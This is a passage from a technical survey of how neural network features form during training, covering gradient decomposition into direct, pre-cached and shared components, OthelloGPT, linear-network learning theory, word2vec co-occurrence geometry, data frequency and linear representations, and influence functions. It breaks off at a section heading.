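The total loss $L$ is a sum of terms $L_j$, one for the prediction made at each position $j$. Consider a single representation $r$, the activation vector at position $i$ after layer $k$. A stop-gradient leaves the value of $r$ unchanged but treats it as a constant when the gradient is computed. Let $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the loss at position $j$ with $r$ held constant in this way. It has the same value as $L_j$, but its gradient omits every path through $r$, so the difference between the two gradients is the part that flows through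 $r$. This gives three components:

$$\text{direct} = \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j>i}\big(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\big)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

Direct learning improves $r$ because $r$ helps predict the next token. Pre-caching improves $r$ because later positions attend to position $i$ and use the information stored there. For example, a previous-token head marks "Dursley" as preceded by "Mrs". This may do little for predicting the word after "Dursley", but an induction head depends on that mark later. Circuit sharing occurs because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. A computation that training builds because it helps at position 40 also runs at position 12, whether or not it helps there.

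The three components add up to $\nabla L$ exactly, because the stop-gradient terms cancel. Positions before $i$ cannot read $r$, so they contribute only to the shared component. The shared component is a remainder that includes direct learning and pre-caching at all other positions, so a large shared component shows that the signal came from elsewhere, but not what kind of signal it was.

### Crediting each route with a feature

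To connect these components to a feature, Rofin and colleagues measure how far the feature still is from its final form. Let $w$ be the direction that a probe finds in the finished model, whose parameters are $\theta^*$. The feature mismatch at parameters $\theta$ is

$$R(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot r_{\theta}(x) - w \cdot r_{\theta^*}(x)\big)^2$$

The influence of a gradient component $G$ is the rate at which the mismatch changes as the parameters move along $G$:

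$$I(G) = \nabla_\theta R \cdot G$$

Gradient descent moves against $G$, so a positive influence means that the component brings the feature closer to its final value. Adding up a component's influence over all training steps gives its integrated influence. The mismatch ends at zero, so for plain gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$, the three sums should together account for the mismatch at the start:

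$$R(\theta_0) \approx \eta \sum_t \big(I_{\text{direct}} + I_{\text{pre-cached}} + I_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

The procedure requires training the model twice. After the first run, the researchers fit a probe for each layer and position they want to study. They then train again with the same starting values, random seed and data order, so that the parameters go through the same values as before. At every batch, they compute the gradients with and without the stop-gradient and multiply each component by the gradient of the mismatch. They can't do this in the first run because neither $w$ nor $\theta^*$ exists yet, and storing every gradient component from that run would take too much disk space.

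Most models train with Adam, an optimizer whose steps are not proportional to the current gradient. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and divides it by the square root of $\hat v$, a running average of their squares. The square of a sum is not the sum of the squares, so the three components don't separate. Rofin and colleagues therefore keep a separate average $m_c$ for each component $c$ but use the same $\hat v$, computed from the full gradient, for all of them:

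$$\Delta\theta_c = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}\cdot\frac{m_c}{1-\beta_1^t}$$

Here $\beta_1$ sets how slowly past gradients fade from the average, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The three parts add up to Adam's actual step, and each can replace $G$ once its sign is reversed. The result describes the run that took place but does not predict a run without one of the components, because removing a component would change $\hat v$ and every later gradient. Testing the effect of removing a component requires removing it during training.

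### Blocking a route

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, introduced the term pre-caching and a way to prevent it, myopic training, in which later positions can still read earlier activations but their losses send no gradient back to them. In one synthetic task, the model sometimes had to sum a function of each of the ten previous inputs, which is much easier if each position computes its own value in advance. A normally trained model reached an error of 0.003, while the myopic model's error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

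Rofin and colleagues block circuit sharing by using one set of parameters for the early positions and another for the rest. Later positions can still attend to activations that the first set produced. They tested both kinds of blocking on two toy tasks, using two-layer transformers and ten random seeds. In Majority, each sequence has ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten copies of the most frequent one (or a random mix if there is a tie). In Conditioned Majority, the second half instead repeats the token that most often followed "A" in the first half. The features of interest are "the most frequent token so far" and "the preceding token is A". Neither feature helps predict the next token during the first half, where that token is random.

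Probes recovered these features worst when both routes were blocked, and restoring either route improved recovery. On Majority, all models still solved the task, with at least 96% accuracy on the first token of the second half. On Conditioned Majority, models with pre-caching scored 99% or 100%, but myopic models scored 76%. Conditioned Majority needs a two-layer circuit much like an induction head, and without pre-caching nothing trains the first layer to mark the tokens that follow "A".

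Integrated influence gave a clear result for Majority. The shared component dominated during the first half, and the direct component took over at the tenth token, where the feature starts to matter. The method worked less well on Conditioned Majority. Pre-caching dominated, as expected, in models with separate parameters for the two halves, but ordinary models showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suggest that these models learned a less robust shortcut.

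### Why OthelloGPT's board is fragile

Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random Othello games. They counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and as useless otherwise. Probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each component's integrated influence.

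| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning supports the useful squares but has no detectable effect on the useless ones. Judging by the midpoints of the intervals, direct learning accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two groups, and circuit sharing supplies almost nine tenths of the signal for useless squares. This makes sense because a disc that doesn't matter now may matter a few moves later, and the same parameters work out its color at every move.

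This helps explain why studies of OthelloGPT disagree. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, conclude that seven language models trained on the game all learn the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy in an unsupervised test. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, are more pessimistic. They fine-tuned models on small sets of labels that depended only on the board, then checked whether the models treated different boards differently. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.62 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.84. All the trained models they tested were especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same moves. When they fine-tuned Mamba, a different kind of network, to output the whole board, its boards often had wrong squares but the right legal moves.

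The same pretraining did help with other questions about the board, raising the transformer's accuracy at telling which color had more discs from 75% to 96%. So the trained models hold a good deal of information about the board, but it is most reliable where it affects the next move, which is the pattern the direct component would produce.

The link is still indirect because Rofin and colleagues measured what probes can read, while Vafa and colleagues measured how other models generalize after fine-tuning. Running the fine-tuning test on models with one route blocked would connect the two. The influence results also cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move, and they come from a single training run, so the intervals don't measure variation between runs.

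Blocking pre-caching in Othello had a larger effect than its small integrated influence might suggest. The myopic model, which was trained with pre-caching blocked, trained unstably, never matched the normal model, and represented the board much less well. Pre-caching may add little to the total influence but build something early on that the other components depend on. The myopic model may also represent the board less well because it is worse at the game.

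### From children's stories to a pretrained model

Rofin and colleagues next trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Myopic models ended with a loss of 3.29 nats, compared with 2.53 for normal ones, so the normal models typically gave the right token about twice the probability. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both. In the normal models, direct influence on these features exceeded pre-cached influence at all four layers. The exception was a feature for how far into the story a token occurs, for which pre-cached influence was larger in the two middle layers. The model had to infer this position from the content, because each training text was an excerpt from a random point in a story.

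Wu and colleagues had found that myopic training raised the loss much less in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, from 3.28 to 3.40 nats. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33 nats. They concluded that small language models mostly leave "breadcrumbs", features that help with the current prediction and also happen to be useful later. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the increase in loss from myopic training grew with model size.

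The two results may differ partly because the two groups block the gradient in different places. Some of an attention head's parameters compute what later positions read from an earlier one. Wu and colleagues let losses at later positions train these parameters and block the gradient only to the computation before them. Rofin and colleagues block both, which also removes some ordinary learning about how to read earlier positions.

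A representation has to help predict the next token and also store information for later positions, and these demands may conflict. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting an extra token after each real one. The extra token makes the prediction, leaving the real token mainly to store information. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 2.458 to 2.390. A control with the same extra computation but no separation of roles reached 2.410, so only about 0.02 nats of the gain came from separating the roles, which suggests that the conflict is real but small.

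Retraining a large model twice is rarely affordable, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues used only the final checkpoint. They removed one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

$$Q(w) = \frac{\text{total change in predictions at later positions}}{\text{change in the next-token prediction}}$$

The measure of change is the KL divergence, which equals the expected rise in loss if the original predictions were correct. Under that assumption, and to first order, $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the final parameters. $Q$ leaves out circuit sharing, which is the largest source of influence for useless squares in Othello. It also describes what a feature does now rather than what built it during training.

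Among 14,565 features, those related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes of the ratio. The highest value, about 13,700, was for a feature that represents class and method definitions in programs. The lowest, 0.002, was for a feature that represents web code referring to scripts and stylesheets. Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal text requires the model to prepare more for later tokens, which would explain the high values but not the low ones. The ratio also becomes very large when removing a feature barely changes the next prediction. This may happen often in code because the next token is often almost certain.

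They also trained a linear map to predict tokens further ahead from the current activations, and it relied less on features with high $Q$ than on those with low $Q$. This favors the breadcrumbs explanation for why a model's activations contain information about upcoming tokens.

### Splitting the loss by parameter or direction

Integrated influence resembles an older method, loss change allocation, which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, used to divide progress among a network's parameters. To first order, one training step changes the loss by

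$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t) \approx \sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_p}\,\big(\theta_{t+1,p} - \theta_{t,p}\big)$$

Each term is parameter $p$'s share of the change in loss, and a negative share means the parameter's movement helped lower the loss. The method is slow because it computes the gradient over the whole training set. In small image classifiers, only 50% to 58% of parameters helped at a typical step. In one network, the last layer's movements raised the loss over training as a whole, and freezing that layer at its random starting values improved the result.

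A single parameter rarely corresponds to a skill, so Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divide each example's change in loss among directions in parameter space. They choose the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints, then group examples whose loss falls at similar times along the same direction. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, they looked for groups of digits that require carrying a one. Such digits made up 97% of their purest group, compared with 79% when they used individual parameters and 51% when they used the undivided loss.

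Some of that advantage comes from having many directions to choose from, since the undivided loss gives only one set of groups. Even random directions produced a group that was 90% pure. The choice of directions mattered more for finding late changes. With the curvature-based directions, 36% of groups improved suddenly after the total loss leveled off, compared with 3% for random directions. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, most directions yielded at least one group with a simple grammatical description. The method can find skills that nobody has labeled, which integrated influence cannot, but it doesn't show how the network represents them.

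Early experiments in gradient interpretability tried to infer a neuron's function from the texts that changed its parameters most. In a three-layer language model, one neuron's parameters shifted sharply on texts containing the word "war". Switching the neuron off often changed the model's prediction to "war", so the neuron had apparently learned to suppress the word. Its activations alone had not revealed this. But the approach found such links for only about 2% of neurons, nearly all in the last layer, and failed for attention heads.

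### A fixed target and a first-order sum

Integrated influence measures progress towards a direction taken from the finished model. Ge and colleagues found that many features in Pythia change direction sharply around step 1,000. Suppose a network first encodes a square's color along one direction and later moves it to another. Integrated influence would give most of the credit to the later updates that rotated the direction, and little to the early updates that made the color available. Fitting new probes at intermediate checkpoints could show how often this happens.

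The sum also assumes that the mismatch changes linearly within each training step. For the loss, Lan and colleagues found that such a first-order sum overstated the total fall by 75% in the best case and by more than forty times in the worst. They cut the error to below 0.3% by also using gradients from within and at the end of each step. The errors for feature mismatch may be smaller or larger, but they are easy to check, because the three integrated influences should add up to the mismatch at the start of training.

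## Can the order and shape of features be derived from the data?

Crosscoders and integrated influence describe a training run after it has finished. For some simplified models, researchers can instead calculate from the training data which features will form, in what order, and how they will be arranged. These calculations are exact only for models far simpler than a transformer, so researchers need to check each prediction on real networks.

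### Why broad distinctions come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) solves the equations for how a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity learns. The input $x$ stands for an item, such as a canary, and the output $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$ is a list of predicted properties, such as "can fly". The product $W_2 W_1$ is itself a matrix, so the network can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't, but having two matrices changes how it learns.

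Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and the network minimizes squared error in small steps. Then the data matter only through $\Sigma$, the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, and the weights follow

$$\tau \frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top(\Sigma - W_2W_1), \qquad \tau \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (\Sigma - W_2W_1)W_1^\top$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that is larger when the learning rate is smaller. A singular value decomposition splits $\Sigma$ into modes:

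$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top$$

Each mode links a pattern over items, $v_\alpha$, to a pattern over properties, $u_\alpha$, with strength $s_\alpha$. One mode might contrast animals with plants, and moving with having roots. If the weights start small and random, the network soon lines up with these modes, and each then grows independently. Let $b$ and $c$ be the weights that carry one mode through the first and second layers. The equations become

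$$\tau \frac{db}{dt} = c\,(s - cb), \qquad \tau \frac{dc}{dt} = b\,(s - cb)$$

From a small start, $b$ and $c$ become nearly equal, so their product $a = cb$ obeys

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

This is an S-curve from the starting value $a_0$ to $s$. Growth is slow at first because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, and both weights are tiny. Setting $a = s/2$ gives the time at which the network has half learned the mode:

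$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}$$

With $a_0 = 0.01$, the network half learns a mode of strength 4 at about $0.75\tau$ and a mode of strength 1 at about $2.30\tau$. A network with a single layer of weights, starting from zero, half learns every mode at the same time, $0.69\tau$, whatever the mode's strength.

Broad distinctions are stronger because they involve more items and properties. One of the paper's examples uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The mode that all four items share then has strength 2.65, the mode that separates animals from plants has strength 1.73, and the two modes that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose each have strength 1.

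The same example shows why a network may temporarily get worse at a fact. When it has learned only what all four items share, its score for "salmon can fly" is 0.25, the average over all items. After it learns to separate animals from plants, the score rises to 0.5, because half of the animals fly. The score falls to zero only when the network separates the canary from the salmon.

Up to a rotation, the hidden representation of item $i$ has the coordinate $\sqrt{a_\alpha(t)}\,v_{\alpha i}$ along mode $\alpha$, so items move apart along each distinction as the network learns it. Saxe and colleagues compared this with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which also separated animals from plants before birds from fish. The agreement is qualitative, and the simulation used a toy dataset.

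The data alone don't determine the order, because it also depends on how training weights the errors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar mathematics to a simplified language model. The model learns the modes one after another with an ordinary squared loss, but learns them all at once with a reweighted loss that the paper also gives.

### When a concept becomes a single direction

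A network may distinguish squares from circles along one direction when the shapes are red and along another when they are blue. A probe trained on red shapes will then do badly on blue ones. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) work out how such directions align during training. They take the difference between the average representations of red squares and red circles, do the same for blue shapes, and measure the cosine similarity $\alpha$ between the two differences. If $\alpha = 1$, the network has a single shape direction.

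In a two-layer linear network whose output layer is always at its optimum, $\alpha$ ends at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ describes the inputs and $\nu_y$ the training targets. Each is the variation that depends on particular combinations of shape and color, divided by the variation that depends on shape alone. If the targets label shape and color separately, $\nu_y$ is zero and the alignment becomes perfect, whatever the inputs are. If both ratios are 0.25, the alignment ends at 0.6.

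It typically rises above its final value before falling back, so further training can make a direction less consistent. Smaller initial weights make the peak higher and keep the network near it for longer.

Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small convolutional networks that classified images of colored shapes, with 20 random seeds. As predicted, larger initial weights lowered the peak, and deeper networks ended up better aligned. But ReLU networks depart from the linear theory. In them, clean targets no longer guarantee a single direction, and the two directions can end up opposed if the inputs are unfavorable enough.

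The theory for very wide networks also implies that ReLU and similar nonlinearities generally weaken an existing alignment. Yang and colleagues tested this on the language model Gemma 4 E2B by removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the representation they measured. Alignment improved for all 18 concepts tested, all contrasts between languages, such as English and Spanish, but probe accuracy on new words rose by only about one percentage point on average. Because they tested a finished model, the result doesn't show that alignment in Gemma rose and fell during training as the theory describes.

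### Word vectors from word counts

The network of Saxe and colleagues needs a list of properties for every item. Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, learns from plain text. It gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors until words that occur near each other have large inner products and randomly paired words have small ones. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a close approximation to this algorithm that they could solve. They replaced the loss with its expansion around zero and weighted the word pairs so that errors on all of them count equally. If the rows of $W$ are the word vectors, the loss becomes

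$$L(W) = \frac{g}{4}\,\|WW^\top - M\|^2 + \text{const}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

$P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, $P_iP_j$ is how often they would by chance, and $g$ is a constant. $M_{ij}$ is 0 for a pair that co-occurs at the chance rate, 1 for a pair that co-occurs at three times that rate, and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs.

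The eigenvectors of $M$ now play the part of the modes. From a small start, the vectors spread out along one eigenvector after another, and each follows an S-curve on a timescale of

$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{\sigma_k^2}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue and $\sigma_k^2$ the initial variance along that direction. The order in which this model learns its features can therefore be read off a table of word counts.

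Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and their approximation of it on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. On a standard test of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", the approximation scored 65.1% and word2vec 68.0%. Vectors computed directly from $M$, without training, scored 66.3%. Vectors computed from the more familiar measure of association, $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, scored only 8.4%. This measure goes to minus infinity for words that never co-occur, so fitting it wastes most of the vectors' capacity on rare pairs.

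The leading directions correspond to common Wikipedia topics: biography, government and geography. Warfare comes about tenth, and by the hundredth direction there is no clear meaning. More abstract relations, such as verb tense, don't have their own direction but combine a handful of leading directions with many noisy ones. As the model learns more directions, the signal-to-noise ratio for such a relation first rises and then falls.

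The neat sequence of steps depends on weighting all pairs equally. In real word2vec, the directions mix somewhat as they grow, though Karkada and colleagues found that the solution still describes the overall course of learning well. It is less clear whether the order carries over to language models. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that recurrent language models learned parts of speech before topics. That seems reasonable for a model trained to predict the next word, which often depends more on grammar than on topic. Word-pair statistics do matter early in Pythia's training. Ge and colleagues found that the model's predictions match them before most of its middle-layer features form. But these are counts of adjacent tokens, whereas word2vec uses counts of words that occur near each other.

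### Circles and trees

Co-occurrence counts may say more about the shape of features than about their timing. Language models tend to place the months of the year on a circle, for example. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain this by a symmetry in the counts. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In the part of $M$ that covers the months, each row is therefore the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves:

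$$\cos\frac{2\pi k t}{12}, \qquad \sin\frac{2\pi k t}{12}$$

where $t$ is the number of the month and $k$ the number of cycles per year. Because co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave, $k=1$, has the largest eigenvalue apart from the constant one. Its cosine and sine place the months on a circle, and the faster waves add ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve. The predicted shapes match those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

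Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia counts, and word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, and a few of them are enough to recover the order. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August".

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the argument to categories. WordNet, a database of English, arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific, and nearby words in the hierarchy co-occur more often. If co-occurrence falls steadily with distance in a regular tree, the leading eigenvectors (after one that varies only with depth) separate the broadest branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues found this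 order in data that list each item's properties, but here it follows from co-occurrence counts alone. Nava and Wyart report the same pattern in word2vec and in the unembedding of Gemma 2B.

This explanation competes with a functional one for the same geometry. Earlier work by Park and colleagues assumed that changing a bird into a fish should leave "animal" unchanged, which implies that the distinction between bird and fish is at right angles to the distinction between animal and non-animal. Word vectors have roughly this geometry too, although they are little more than a compressed table of counts. The geometry is therefore weak evidence that it arose in a language model because it allows such edits, but the model may still use it.

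The comparisons with language models use fully trained models, so they support the predicted shapes but not an order of learning. The theory also gives each word one fixed vector, but a transformer's representation of a word depends on context. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues do not explain why.

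### How many mentions make a fact linear?

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between counts and representations in real training runs. They studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For some relations, one linear map converts the model's representation of the subject ("France") into its representation of the answer ("Paris"). They tested each map by using it to edit one subject's representation so that the model would give another subject's answer. The map's causality score is the share of these edits that succeed.

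They counted how often subject and answer occurred in the same training sequence, up to each of eight checkpoints of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. The average count for a relation correlated with its causality score at 0.82. Counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59) correlated less strongly. Causality averaged above 0.9 once the average count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B and 4,000 in OLMo-1B, no matter when in training that happened. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model for which they had only final counts, the threshold was about 2,000.

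If the thresholds hold, the order of the data predicts when a relation becomes linear. Pairs that co-occur 20 times per billion tokens would reach OLMo-7B's threshold after 50 billion tokens.

Merullo and colleagues found these thresholds by measurement, not from a theory, but the linear network suggests why total exposure might matter. Multiplying the half-learning time by the mode's strength gives

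$$\frac{s\,t_{1/2}}{\tau} = \frac12\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}$$

which is 2.99 for a mode of strength 4 and 2.30 for a mode of strength 1. A fourfold difference in strength changes the exposure required by only about 30%. The analogy is loose, because a mode's strength is not a count of mentions.

A linear map can form below the threshold, and a model can know facts without such a map. OLMo-7B names a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given examples, but the causality score for this relation is only 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occur only about 21 times on average in its training data. The evidence is correlational, because Merullo and colleagues didn't change the data and retrain. Common relations, many of which involve countries, may be easier to represent for other reasons. Three models are also too few to establish that larger ones need fewer mentions.

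A language model's linear maps can also be used to estimate, at least roughly, how often answers occurred in its training data. A statistical model fitted to OLMo-7B's maps made estimates for GPT-J that were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When fitted to GPT-J and tested on OLMo, it did only slightly better than guessing the average (49% against 41%).

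### Weights that match gradients

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a general formula for what each layer learns. They published a later version in Science in 2024. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, then $W^\top W$ shows which directions of the input the layer amplifies. They propose that during training

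$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \frac1n\sum_{p=1}^n \nabla f(h_p)\,\nabla f(h_p)^\top$$

where $f$ is the rest of the network, from this layer to the output, and $h_p$ is the layer's input for training example $p$. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product. Its diagonal shows how sensitive the output is to each entry of $h$, so the formula means that a layer amplifies whatever the predictions depend on most.

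In fully connected networks trained on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. For the first layer of networks trained on photographs of faces, it was above 0.97 on four tasks. The matrices can also reveal unwanted features. A network that was 90.8% accurate at detecting lipstick relied on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2.

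The formula is proved only for special cases, such as training one layer at a time from zero. The experiments use fully connected networks, not transformers. The gradients on the right-hand side of the formula come from the trained network, so the formula relates two properties of that network and doesn't predict either from the data.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues derive features from data with a related method, the Recursive Feature Machine. It starts with a kernel machine, a model that predicts by comparing a new input with each training example. It computes the gradients of this model, uses them to reweight the inputs, fits the model again and repeats. The reweighting adapts the kernel machine's measure of similarity to the task, which is a form of feature learning. On two collections of tabular tasks, the method beat the best earlier methods, including neural networks.

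### A kernel that changes during training

A standard kernel machine computes

$$y(x) = \sum_i a_i\,K(x, x_i) + b$$

The kernel $K$ measures the similarity between the new input $x$ and the training example $x_i$, and $a_i$ is that example's coefficient. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that neural networks have this form too. If the gradient steps are very small, the output for $x$ changes at the rate

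$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i L'_i(t)\,k_t(x,x_i), \qquad k_t(x,x_i) = \nabla_\theta y(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta y(x_i)$$

$L'_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for example $i$. The tangent kernel $k_t$ measures how far a change in the parameters that alters the output for $x_i$ also alters the output for $x$. Adding up these changes over the whole run gives

$$y(x) = y_0(x) - \sum_i \int L'_i(t)\,k_t(x,x_i)\,dt$$

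where $y_0$ is the untrained network's output. Domingos calls $\int k_t\,dt$ the path kernel. Dividing each term by it gives the coefficient

$$a_i = -\frac{\int L'_i\,k_t\,dt}{\int k_t\,dt}$$

But this coefficient depends on $x$. Suppose $-L'_i$ is 1 in the first half of training and 0.1 in the second. Then $a_i$ is 1 for an input that the network treats as similar to $x_i$ only in the first half, and 0.1 for an input that it treats as similar only in the second half. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) defines a kernel machine as having a single set of coefficients that applies to every input. Domingos acknowledges the difference in a remark, and also gives a version that moves the loss slope inside the kernel, so that every coefficient is −1. That kernel is no longer symmetric, because it includes the loss slope for $x_i$ but not for $x$.

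The assumption of very small steps is easier to remove. For an ordinary gradient step of size $\eta$, from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the change in output is exactly

$$y_{t+1}(x) - y_t(x) = -\eta\sum_i L'_i(\theta_t)\;\bar g_t(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta y(x_i;\theta_t)$$

where $\bar g_t(x)$ is the gradient for $x$ averaged along the straight line between the two parameter settings. Summing over all steps gives the final prediction without approximation. But this doesn't turn the network into an ordinary kernel machine, because the loss slopes still change from step to step, and the gradients for $x$ and $x_i$ now come from different parameter settings.

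Domingos concluded that deep learning may not discover new representations, because it relies on the gradients of a function chosen in advance. The function's form is fixed, but its gradients depend on the current parameters, which depend on the data. If the tangent kernel kept its initial value, the network's measure of similarity would not depend on the labels, so two faces would be just as similar when the task was to detect glasses as when it was to detect smiles.

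The linear network shows how inaccurate a fixed-kernel approximation can be. In its growth equation, $\tau\,da/dt = 2a(s-a)$, the factor $2a$ is the tangent kernel along that mode. With $a_0 = 0.01$, the kernel grows from 0.02 to 8 for a mode of strength 4, and from 0.02 to 2 for a mode of strength 1. If the kernel stayed at 0.02, both modes would take about $34\tau$ to reach half strength. The network would learn far more slowly, and it would no longer learn broad distinctions before finer ones.

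Domingos reports no experiments, but the identity itself doesn't require any. It divides the change in a prediction among the training examples. Like integrated influence, it describes only the run that took place and doesn't predict the result of training without one of those examples.

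## How is the effect of one training example estimated?

The most reliable way to learn how one training example affected a network is to retrain the network without it. Doing this for millions of examples would take too much computation, so researchers estimate how the network would change if an example counted slightly less. The standard tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced it to deep learning.

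### Deriving the influence function

Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimize the total loss $C(\theta)$ over all training examples. Now give one example $z$ some extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes $C(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. Setting $\epsilon = -1$ removes the example. The best parameters $\theta(\epsilon)$ depend on this weight, and at a minimum the gradient is zero:

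$$\nabla C(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

This holds for every $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. At $\epsilon = 0$ this gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $C$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For any quantity $f$ that depends smoothly on the parameters, the chain rule then gives the influence of $z$ on $f$:

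$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Removing $z$ should change $f$ by about $-I_f(z)$.

The quantity $f$ can be the loss on a test sentence, a single activation, or the reading of a probe, $w \cdot r_\theta(x)$. For an activation or a probe, only $\nabla f$ changes, because backpropagation starts from the representation instead of the output. The probe direction $w$ stays fixed, so if removing an example rotated a feature to a new direction without weakening it, the estimate would still show a drop in the probe's reading.

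Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and fits it to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimizing the sum of half the squared errors. The best value is the average, $w = 3$. Each example adds 1 to the curvature, so $H = 3$, and the loss gradient for the example 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$. Its influence on $w$ is $-\tfrac13 \times (-3) = 1$, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower $w$ by 1. Removing it actually lowers $w$ by 1.5, from 3 to 1.5. The estimate is too small because the formula divides by the curvature of all three examples, but removing one reduces the curvature from 3 to 2, and $-3/2 = -1.5$.

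The error in the estimate depends on the share of the data removed. With a million numbers instead of three, the error from removing one would be negligible, but it becomes significant again when researchers remove many examples at once. In this model, removing a fifth of the data has an effect 25% larger than predicted.

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other examples. Removing $z$ moves the parameters only slightly in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, but it can move them much further in directions where that loss would barely change.

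Their example is a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. If the estimate leaves out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 seems to help the model recognize a given 7, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images have a nonnegative dot product. When the inverse Hessian is included, many 7s turn out to be harmful, because they are so unlike the test image that training on them makes the model less confident that the test image is a 7.

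### What a damped influence function estimates

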